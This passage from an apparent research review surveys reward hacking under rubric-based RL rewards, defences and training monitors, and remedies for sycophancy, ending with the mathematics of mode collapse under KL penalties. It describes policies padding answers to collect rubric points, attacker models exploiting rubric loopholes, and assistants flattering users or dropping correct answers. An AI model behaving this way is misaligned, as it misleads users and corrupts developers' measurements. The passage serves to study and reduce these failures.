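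Judging without the rubrics, the panel rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower overall. Responses had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The rubrics help to explain why. It is much easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it could go wrong, and 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while only 8.6% rewarded accuracy or restraint.

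The size of the reversal depends partly on the instructions the researchers gave the judges. For judging without a rubric, these included a score for conciseness and a penalty for long lists that contain several errors. The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench's prompts, whose physician-written rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on accuracy and restraint. With ties excluded, the panel preferred the original model on 57% of these prompts, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. The researchers did a single training run in each setting.

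A second group has since found a similar reversal with three runs per method. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics. On HealthBench, the model's score on the detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria, which assess whether the response gets the main decision right for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text.

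The paper attributes the problem to adding up points, which lets a response make up for a missed decision with easy extras, as the long response about the baby did. The researchers checked this before any training by editing the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered the reward by 0.9 points, about the same size of change as a harmless paraphrase produced.

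Their repair, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if every criterion in it is met. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its credit for a fault such as delaying urgent care. This raised the physicians' score from 26.0 to 36.8 without lowering the detailed score, but the untrained model had scored 54.1. Shortening the answers by 42% made no difference. Raising the KL penalty restored the physicians' score only when the penalty was high enough to stop the policy from learning.

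A rubric can also reward the wrong thing. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) had eleven models write rubrics for questions that could not be answered from the supplied evidence. One question asked for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence didn't include this number, but a model-written rubric gave full credit for "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials existed. A response that made this claim scored 100, and an honest one scored 36.

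Across 150 such questions, an attacking model could exploit between 8% and 26% of each model's rubrics. On 45 harder questions, it could exploit at least 36% of each model's rubrics, but it never exploited rubrics based on a checked statement of what the evidence allowed. These rates depend on which verifier decides whether an answer is dishonest. For one set of 45 rubrics, changing only the verifier raised the rate from 33% to 76%. The study trained no policies, so it doesn't measure how often policies would learn to exploit these loopholes during training.

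### Rubric Dropout

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rubric unchanged but removes a random 30% to 50% of its criteria from the reward at each training step. It removes the same criteria for every response to a prompt so that the scores stay comparable. A shortcut that satisfies one generic criterion earns no reward when that criterion is removed.

The policies were Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from a different developer, scored the policies on new prompts with different rubrics. The baseline was the same training with the full rubric. The table shows Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policies.

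| Training reward | Best score in 600 steps | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, half the criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, half the criteria dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Most of the benefit of dropout comes after the peak. In science, the policy trained on full rubrics fell 21.5 points from its best score by step 600, and the one trained with dropout fell 16.4. A developer who stopped the full-rubric run at its peak would do better than one who used dropout and trained to step 600. But finding the peak requires an independent judge, and the one used here cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge.

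The medical gains may be no larger than the variation between runs. The researchers repeated one dropout setting, 50% with the 4-billion-parameter model, which averaged 26.2 in the first run and 23.1 in the second. The full-rubric run averaged 23.2. Dropping 60% of the criteria made the 8-billion-parameter medical policy slightly worse than the baseline.

A variant called Block Dropout removes similarly worded criteria together. If three criteria require the same thing, dropping each with probability 0.5 removes all three an eighth of the time, while dropping them as a block removes them half the time. The reported gain over ordinary dropout is 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8 comes from comparing one block run with the weaker of the two repeated runs just mentioned, and averaging both runs of each method reduces it to about 0.9.

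The claim that Rubric Dropout reduces late reward hacking is graded "shown in one setting", and the support is clearest in science. The evaluating judge was independent of the training judge, but it also scored by rubric, so it could have the same bias toward thorough answers over good ones.

### RubricArmor

RubricArmor (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Rubric Armor*) tries to close loopholes in a rubric before training. One language model attacks the rubric by writing a response that meets every criterion but still fails the task, such as an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but puts it in Asia. If a second check confirms the defect, the system revises the rubric so that the response loses points. The process runs for up to seven rounds, but stops early if three pass without an accepted change.

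Across nine test sets, the resulting rubrics picked the better response 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go and 74.0% for the best competing method, taken from *Chasing the Tail*. The number of criteria hardly grew. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad response.

The evidence on training is weaker. The researchers trained three small Qwen models on 2,000 user requests and compared the results for each model on five measures. RubricArmor came first in 13 of the 15 comparisons, often by a small margin. For Qwen3-4B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 39.95% before training, 42.15% with the best competing rubrics and 42.43% with RubricArmor. The training judge was GPT-4.1-mini and the evaluator was GPT-4.1, so a policy that learned to score well with one could also score well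 with the other. The paper does not track a proxy reward against an independent score during training, and it describes its evidence on reward hacking as "indirect". Under the grades used here, the claim that RubricArmor prevents reward hacking is "untested", although the rubrics themselves improved.

### When rubrics help and what to monitor

The results depend heavily on the type of task. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained policies in other domains and had two judges, working without a rubric, compare them with the original model. The table shows how often each judge preferred the original.

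| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Rubric training clearly improved the scores these judges gave to writing, though the scores could not have shown whether all the pieces resembled one another. It did harm in medicine, where one decision can outweigh everything else in the answer. In science, whether it helped depends entirely on which judge is used.

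The claim that rubrics prevent reward hacking is therefore "mixed". The failures above do not show whether rubrics are harder to exploit than a single score, because those studies did not train a matching policy on a learned reward model. Some evidence suggests that rubrics are more useful. According to Qin and colleagues, *Rubrics as Rewards* reports relative gains of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions with known answers, over judges that give one overall rating.

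A team that trains on rubrics can start with the editing test. Take some existing answers, delete the most important sentence or add an irrelevant fact, and see how the reward changes. If the deletion costs almost nothing, the rubric needs work before training starts. During training, four checks cover different faults:

- Comparing the policy with the original model without the rubric, using people or a judge from another family, can reveal what the rubric omits.
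- Having a stronger judge re-mark a sample of newly credited criteria shows whether the training judge is making more mistakes over time.
- Tracking response length and the number of false claims gives an early sign that the policy is collecting points by adding material.
- Reading early and late responses side by side exposes habits, such as self-praise, that look harmless in a single answer.

An agent can do some of that reading. Wang, Hao and colleagues built one that compares responses across training, and it located the start of the six CHERRL hacks to within 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined each sampled step on its own missed three of the six. Every run in that comparison contained a hack, so it doesn't measure the rate of false alarms.

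Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample responses, and measure how much less probable those responses become when the rubric is removed. In all four runs, this gap reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, while the weak judges' rewards kept rising to the end. But the gap also kept shrinking in the strong-judge medical run, whose final policy lost to the original model when the panel judged without the rubric. A team can use the signal to tell when the policy has stopped learning the rubric, but not to detect what the rubric leaves out.

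## Written principles and instructions against sycophancy

Written principles are supposed to reduce sycophancy by keeping the raters' liking for agreement out of the reward. Simpler remedies skip the training and tell the model not to flatter. Whether either works depends on the kind of sycophancy, and researchers have tested three:

- Factual sycophancy: the model endorses a false claim, or drops a correct answer because the user objects.
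- Feedback sycophancy: the model judges a poem or an argument more kindly because the user wrote it or likes it.
- Social sycophancy: the model takes the user's side in a dispute, or approves of the user's conduct or self-image, when a candid friend would not.

A model that defends correct answers to trivia questions may still tell every user that their poem is wonderful.

### Why preference training can reward agreement

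Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the cause of sycophancy in human preference data. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses by 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and fitted a model to predict from these features which response people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, but its effect was modest. No single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6%. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

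They also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, preferred a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception to a plain correction 95% of the time. This figure exaggerates the problem, because the researchers had used a similar reward model to pick each sycophantic answer from 4,096 candidates, while the plain correction gave no explanation. Detail and polish may therefore account for much of the gap. The reward model usually preferred corrections that explained the error, but it still preferred the sycophantic answer 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers who could not look anything up also tended to prefer these corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

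A larger audit from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker preference for agreement. It graded how strongly each response in three public preference datasets validated the user. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the preferred response was the more validating one 35.5% of the time and the less validating one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of this preference came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. On invalid moral claims, the datasets differed sharply, with Chatbot Arena voters favouring validation by 23.4 points and Community Alignment annotators leaning slightly against it. Whether human feedback rewards flattery therefore depends on who rates which claims, and under what instructions.

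Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such a bias in the reward makes the policy more sycophantic. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and divide the reference model's possible responses into those that agree and those that correct. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing responses and m₀ the same average over the correcting ones, where r is the reward and β the weight of the KL penalty. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this weight.) By the exact solution to the penalised objective,

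odds of agreeing after training = odds before × m₁/m₀.

If the reference model agrees 30% of the time and the reward model scores every agreeing response 0.2 higher than every correcting one, training with β = 0.1 raises agreement to 76%.

The average reward alone does not determine whether training increases or reduces agreement. Suppose now that all correcting responses score 0, while nine in ten agreeing responses score −0.2 and the tenth scores 0.5. Agreeing responses score lower on average, and at β = 1 training reduces agreement slightly, from 30% to 28%. But at β = 0.1, the few high-scoring agreeing responses become much more frequent, and agreement rises to 87%. A reward model can therefore appear to discourage sycophancy in a short or gentle training run but increase it in a longer one.

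Shapira and colleagues measured how common the problem is by generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of a set of factual questions and scoring them with public reward models. The agreeing responses earned a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As n grew, best-of-n selected more sycophantic answers on those prompts and less sycophantic ones on the rest.

This helps to explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results when they optimised against Claude 2's reward model. Reinforcement learning increased feedback sycophancy and made the model repeat users' mistakes more often, while best-of-n sampling with a different starting model reduced some factual sycophancy. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning, so pretraining or supervised fine-tuning must have contributed.

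### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount λ from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. The smallest deduction that stops training from increasing agreement on a prompt is

λ = max( 0, β · log(m₁/m₀) ).

In the first example above, this gives 0.2, and agreement stays at 30%. They prove that this deduction produces the policy closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would have reached, among all policies no more sycophantic than the reference model. The correction cannot remove sycophancy that the reference model already has.

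It also requires a detector that recognises agreement and a way to know which users are mistaken. Without the second, the penalty would also fall on agreement with users who are right, a side effect that Fein and colleagues ran into. A policy could also learn forms of agreement that the detector misses, such as leaving out inconvenient facts. Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with their correction. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy in best-of-n by subtracting a detected agreement signal from the reward. Agreement penalties in general are therefore "shown in one setting", and the version from Shapira and colleagues is "untested".

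### What Constitutional AI does, and what its paper measured

Constitutional AI is the best-known form of principle-based feedback. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Constitutional AI* (2022) to make a model harmless without human labels for harmfulness. It works as follows:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers prompts that people or other models wrote to provoke harmful replies.
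2. The model reads its own answer together with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and writes a critique of the answer.
3. It rewrites the answer in the light of the critique. Steps 2 and 3 can repeat with other principles.
4. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.
5. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A judge model reads a principle and indicates which answer satisfies it better, and its probabilities become a preference label.
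6. Developers fit a reward model to these labels together with human labels for helpfulness, then train the policy against it with reinforcement learning.

The main outcomes were helpfulness and harmlessness, which crowdworkers rated by comparing pairs of responses. Bai and colleagues reported that the model was less harmful and less evasive. They did not measure sycophancy, so their paper does not support the often repeated claim that Constitutional AI made Claude less sycophantic.

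Step 6 is a reason to doubt the claim, because only the harmlessness labels were based on the principles, and people still labelled helpfulness. Sharma and colleagues describe the same split for Claude 2's reward model, and they found the preference for agreement in human helpfulness labels. Constitutional AI in this form therefore doesn't remove the likely source of the bias.

Xue Zhang's *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) repeated the procedure on an open model, Llama 3 8B, where it cut the success rate of attacks by about 41% and helpfulness by about 10%. The study did not measure sycophancy either.

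### Two direct tests of written criteria

An adequate test would train two policies that differ only in whether the judge is given a principle against sycophancy, then measure sycophancy independently. No published study does exactly this for Constitutional AI, but two experiments come close.

In a side experiment, Sharma and colleagues added a short exchange to the start of each conversation that Claude 2's reward model scored. In the exchange, the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees to give them. They changed nothing else about the reward model. They then used the reward model, with and without the exchange, for best-of-n selection from up to 32 responses. With the exchange, it consistently selected less sycophantic answers on tests of both feedback and factual sycophancy.

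A harder test used up to 4,096 answers per prompt from a model instructed to be sycophantic. The request for truth helped again, but a perfect judge would have done much better. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers chosen by the ordinary reward model were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for the perfect judge, which sometimes had few truthful answers to choose from.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write two rubrics for each, one rewarding the value and one rewarding its opposite. The prompt did not mention sycophancy, yet the rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." They then trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO for 1,000 steps under each rubric and measured how often the resulting policy endorsed, or failed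 to challenge, a claim that needed correcting.

| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Value rewarded (average of 20) | 39.88% |
| Neutral judge | 37.89% |
| Opposite rewarded (average of 20) | 36.93% |

The rubric that rewarded the value produced more sycophancy in all 20 pairs. The average difference grew from 0.34 points at step 10 to 2.95 at step 1,000 and might have kept growing. The wording of written criteria can therefore make a policy more sycophantic by accident, and writing "be supportive" into a constitution might have this effect.

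Rewarding the opposite of these values reduced inappropriate agreement by only about one point compared with the neutral judge. The researchers had also selected these values because they made judges favour sycophantic answers. For 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions. The grader was another language model, although it matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 examples.

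The claim that asking a judge to favor truthful responses reduces sycophancy is "shown in one setting", where the judge selects among responses. The claim that Constitutional AI reduces sycophancy is "untested".

### Why comparing assistants does not settle the question

Sharma and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat. All five gave more positive feedback on work the user claimed to like. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, most for Llama 2 and least for GPT-4.

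This does not show that principle-based feedback fails. The five products differed in their pretraining data, size, raters and reward models, and any of these differences could hide a benefit of the principles. Claude 1.3 might have been even worse without them.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found rates of inappropriate agreement ranging from 0.18% to 47.88% across 14 newer models, with some Claude models among the lowest. Anthropic had changed almost everything about its training by then, so the low rates cannot be attributed to any particular change.

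Later work at Anthropic gives some reason to think that training on principles can change behaviour broadly. In "Teaching Claude Why" (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues found that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how the model should act and why. Training on cases resembling the test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. These results support teaching reasons as well as examples, but the main test measured misconduct in fictional scenarios rather than sycophancy.

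Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was less optimistic, writing in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If so, a principle that stops a model from endorsing false claims may not stop it from overpraising poems.

### Telling the model not to flatter

An instruction in the prompt needs no training, and anyone can try it. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 found it unreliable.

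Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested social sycophancy. They wrote 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates over dishes, with an account from each side. The model always saw both accounts and had to side with the user or the other person. The researchers swapped which account belonged to the user and measured the shift in the model's preference in logits (the logarithm of the odds), where an unbiased model would score 0.

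GPT-4.1 scored 9.34 in the user's favour, meaning that swapping the labels multiplied the odds by about 11,000. When told not to be sycophantic, it scored −5.94, a bias against the user. Telling it to ignore who was asking, or to imagine that it did not know, left a bias of 2.5 to 6.6 towards the user. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B began at 16.10 and stayed above 11 under every instruction.

Hiding the user's identity reduced the model's bias far more than any instruction did. Christian and Mazor gave the dispute to a fresh copy of the model, with the sides labelled by random letters, then showed the copy's verdict to the original, which usually adopted it. Both models still adopted the copy's verdict more often when it favoured the user. The models also rarely consulted a copy without prompting, and often gave it too little information when they did, so a developer would have to build this step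 into the product.

*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measured how far a user's expressed opinion moves a model's answer to contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether video games make children smarter. The score is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between how often the model gives an answer when the user leans towards it and how often it gives that answer when the user leans away. A score of 0 means no influence, and 1 means the model gives the answer ten times as often when the user leans towards it as when the user leans away. Instructing the models not to be sycophantic lowered the score for some of the six models tested, but raised it for Llama 4 Scout and made Claude Haiku 4.5 contradict the user even more. The instruction helped least when the user sounded most certain, which was also when sycophancy was strongest.

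In *Beacon*, Pandey, Puniya and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a candid and a flattering reply to 75 requests, many of them for advice about work or relationships. The researchers analysed each model's mistakes and wrote a tailored instruction for it, for example to disregard the user's feelings and focus on the logic. Gemma 2 27B then chose the candid reply 61.3% of the time, down from 93.3%. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 88.0% to 78.7%, GPT-4o's score did not change, and Mixtral chose the candid reply to one more request than before. The models chose between finished replies rather than writing their own, so the test may not predict how these instructions would affect a conversation.

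### Asking for reasoning instead

Prompts that make the model think before it answers have worked better, at least on questions with short answers. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, asked three models multiple-choice questions in six languages and then challenged their answers without suggesting alternatives. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned about half of its correct answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and nearly two thirds on a general knowledge test. GPT-5.4 mini abandoned just over a fifth on each. The table shows how much four prompts changed these rates, in percentage points, with TruthfulQA first and general knowledge second.

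| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | +3.5 / −4.0 | −13.1 / −26.0 | −16.4 / −14.2 |
| Treat the question as a third party's | +1.8 / +13.5 | −19.1 / −11.3 | −5.3 / +0.1 |
| Reason step by step | −22.0 / −28.0 | −24.9 / −32.9 | −14.7 / −13.2 |
| Translate into English and reason there | −22.6 / −22.9 | −26.7 / −34.1 | −18.2 / −16.4 |

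The plain instruction had no reliable effect on Llama, but it worked slightly better than step-by-step reasoning on GPT-5.4 mini. Developers therefore need to test an instruction on the model they intend to use it with.

Part of the benefit of reasoning may come from more accurate initial answers. Translating into English raised GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy on the general knowledge questions from 79.5% to 87.8% before any challenge, although it did not help on TruthfulQA. A prompt that prevents every change of answer would also prevent useful corrections, because when a model changed a wrong answer under pressure, the new answer was correct 40% to 45% of the time.

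Bhalla and Gligorić designed a more specific exercise, with ten worked examples in which the model notes what the user suggests, considers what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, and then answers from general knowledge. At a medium level of user certainty, Llama 4 Scout's score fell from 0.97 to 0.07. Most other models also came close to zero, though Gemma 3 4B still followed confident users and Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted them more than before. In a separate check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still changed its answer when the prompt contained real evidence.

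Much of the gain might have come from having any room to reason, rather than from imagining the opposite opinion, because the models had to answer in a single token when they weren't given this exercise. Even so, two groups found that reasoning helped on different models and tasks, without using a judge model. The claim that reasoning prompts reduce factual sycophancy is graded "shown in several settings", and the claim that a plain instruction reduces sycophancy is graded "mixed". Neither grade covers feedback on a user's own work, which these four studies barely address.

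### Training and editing models against sycophancy

Other remedies change the model itself. Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on synthetic questions in which the user's opinion has no bearing on the right answer, an approach that is widely used. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with their own method, which retrains only the roughly 3% of neurons in certain layers that best predict sycophancy. The table shows how often two Gemma 2 models chose the answer that matched the user's stated views.

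| Model and training | AI research | Politics | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, untrained | 91.3% | 50.2% | 90.4% |
| 2B, synthetic data | 49.3% | 49.1% | 79.7% |
| 2B, selected neurons | 50.0% | 79.6% | 50.2% |
| 9B, untrained | 98.6% | 74.2% | 98.7% |
| 9B, synthetic data | 98.6% | 74.6% | 98.7% |
| 9B, selected neurons | 83.4% | 86.1% | 60.8% |

Synthetic data worked on the smaller model and had no effect on the larger one. Neuron editing reduced agreement about AI research and philosophy but increased it on politics in both models, although the paper's text reports a reduction there too. Scores near 50% are ambiguous because a model that picked answers at random would get the same result.

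The gains did not carry over to other kinds of sycophancy. Neuron editing made the 9B model less likely to mirror the user's position, but its score for accepting delusional statements rose from 3.00 to 3.43. Synthetic data also raised that score in both models.

Consistency training uses the model's own answers as the training target. Developers record how the model answers a neutral question, add a cue such as "I think the answer is B", and train the model to answer as it did before. Chua and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way on one kind of cue and reduced biased reasoning by 86% on new tasks, and by an average of 37% for kinds of cue that were not in the training data. Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) reduced sycophancy in Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same method and with a variant that matches the model's internal activations. The method needs a version of the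 prompt without the cue. That is easy to write for a trivia question, but when a user describes a quarrel with their sister, the whole prompt reflects the user's point of view and there is no separate cue to remove. If the model's answer to the neutral prompt is wrong, the training also teaches it to repeat that error when the cue is present.

Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state while it writes, without changing its weights. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, used it to lower Qwen2.5-7B's average sycophancy, as scored by GPT-4.1 mini, from 80.2 to 38.7. The test instructed the model to be sycophantic, so the result shows that steering can counteract an instruction, but it may not transfer to sycophancy that comes from training. Setting only the activation along the steered direction to its value from a non-sycophantic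 run accounted for less than a third of the difference in behaviour, so steering can suppress sycophancy without changing most of what produces it.

Pandey and colleagues also tried steering on Qwen2.5-7B, and its accuracy on 45 held-out items rose from 66.7% to 75.8%, a difference of about four items. But errors of hedged agreement, in which the model avoids saying that the user is wrong, rose from 4 to 7, so some open flattery may have turned into hedging.

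Editing a model's components can also damage other abilities that depend on them. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) describes a suitable check for experiments that switch off attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between tokens. It reports accuracy on neutral questions, accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer, and how often the model adopts that answer. If the model has merely become worse at everything, its accuracy on the neutral questions will fall.

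Developers could also clean the preference data before training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking how often a dataset rewards responses that validate invalid claims, then reweighting the data, but they did not train a model on reweighted data.

| Remedy | Kind of sycophancy mainly tested | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic counter-examples | Echoing the user's opinions | Mixed |
| Consistency training | Factual | Shown in several settings |
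| Retraining selected neurons | Echoing the user's opinions | Mixed |
| Activation steering | Social, and a general judge's score | Shown in one setting |
| Cleaned preference data | None | Untested |

### The GPT-4o update as a case from practice

A written principle competed with a reward in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The company's published rules for model behaviour already included an instruction not to be sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI concluded that the reward from users' clicks and several other changes had together weakened the reward that kept sycophancy in check, although each change had looked beneficial alone.

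The case also fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues, who expect the bias towards agreement to be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. Thumbs-up clicks always come from the person who wrote the prompt. A team that uses such feedback could test the conjecture by having other people rate a sample of the same conversations.

OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. This was a quick way to limit the harm, but the next day the company began a full return to the previous version of the model.

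To reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training, according to the model's system card. On OpenAI's offline test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the reasoning version 0.040. In early measurements in ChatGPT, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

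These are large reductions in a product that people use, which none of the experiments above show. They are weaker evidence about the cause, because GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in much more than this reward. The evaluation, like the training signal, was a sycophancy score, so both could miss the same problems. A single score also does not separate factual, feedback and social sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) rated agreement and flattery separately in models' replies to 60 opening messages. Across models released over time, it found no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy on either measure.

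Tests that use a single opening message leave out what an assistant remembers about its user. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Developers whose products have memory should therefore test any remedy with the memory switched on.

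## The training objective and mode collapse

A KL penalty can limit the damage from reward hacking, and guides often say it also preserves variety by keeping the policy close to a more varied reference model. Some developers add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many responses. We can use a little algebra to work out the most variety either method can preserve.

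### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the penalised objective is

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

Define a distribution π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β · log( π\*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β · log Z. If we substitute this for r(y), the reference model cancels and the objective becomes

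β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*).

The policy cannot change Z, so the best policy is the one that minimises the KL divergence. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π\*, the exact solution given in the first section. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat π\* as the result of a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also observe that maximising reward with no penalty leads to a degenerate distribution.

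For two responses a and b, Z cancels as well:

log( π\*(a) / π\*(b) ) = log( π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ) + ( r(a) − r(b) ) / β.

The table applies this to three cases.

| Reference split | Rewards | β = 1 | β = 0.228 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | First response better by 0.5 | 62% / 38% | 90% / 10% | 99.3% / 0.7% |
| 90% / 10% | Equal | 90% / 10% | 90% / 10% | 90% / 10% |
| 90% / 10% | Second response better by 0.5 | 85% / 15% | 50% / 50% | 6% / 94% |

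In the first row, the odds in favour of the better response are exp(0.5/β), which is 1.65 at β = 1 and 148 at β = 0.1. Many developers use much smaller values of β. At β = 0.001, a reward gap of only 0.1 makes the better response about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

The second row describes most training on verifiable rewards. The penalty keeps the starting split between answers, so no value of β makes the rarer answer more common. If supervised fine-tuning has already made a model repetitive, the penalty will keep it that way.

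Which response is more likely depends on β only in the third row. There, the two responses are equally likely at β = 0.5 / log 9, or about 0.228. A higher β favours the familiar response, and a lower β favours the better one.

The exponential in the formula is always greater than zero, so the best policy gives some probability to every response that the reference model can give. An appendix to *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses this property to argue that KL and entropy terms prevent mode collapse. The argument is weak because a probability above zero can still be too small for the response ever to appear in practice. At β = 0.01, the worse response in the first row has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²².

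### Collapse as the correct solution

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) concludes that collapse is often the correct solution to the objective rather than a failure to optimise it. When the KL penalty's weight, β, is low, the best policy concentrates on the highest reward. When correct answers earn equal rewards, the best policy leaves the rare ones rare. In a small simulation, two good responses earned 0.75 and 1.0. The paper's formula predicted that the policy's preference between them would switch at β = 0.132, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

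In another experiment, Qwen2.5-3B had to pick 1 or 2 at random and received the same reward for either number if the format was right. The runs covered several penalty weights and random seeds. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the policy ended up giving only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the model had favoured before training.

This collapse is more severe than the formula predicts. The rewards were equal, so the best policy would have kept the original ratio of 1s to 2s. Some runs evidently settled on 2, which the best policy would never favour. The objective's best policy can't explain those runs, so something about the course of training must matter too.

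The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, called MARA, changes the reward of every response above a quality threshold to

r(z) + β · log( π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) ),

where z is the good response that the reference model finds most probable. In the tied case above with β = 0.1, and a reward of 1 for each answer, the rarer answer would earn 1 + 0.1 · log 9, or about 1.22. This is exactly enough to make the best policy split evenly. In the number test, many MARA runs came close to an even split and still learned the format.

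The results on open-ended chat were less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B against a reward model and tested it on creative prompts. The model gave 4.01 distinct kinds of response before training, 3.96 after ordinary GRPO, and 4.14 or 4.62 after MARA, depending on the type of KL penalty, with standard errors of about 0.25. A second reward model also scored MARA's responses higher than GRPO's. However, variety of meaning fell from 0.220 to between 0.186 and 0.193 in every trained model, and MARA did no better than GRPO. This was measured with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. The claim that MARA preserves variety is graded "shown in one setting", mainly because of the number test.

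### Does expected reward cause the collapse?

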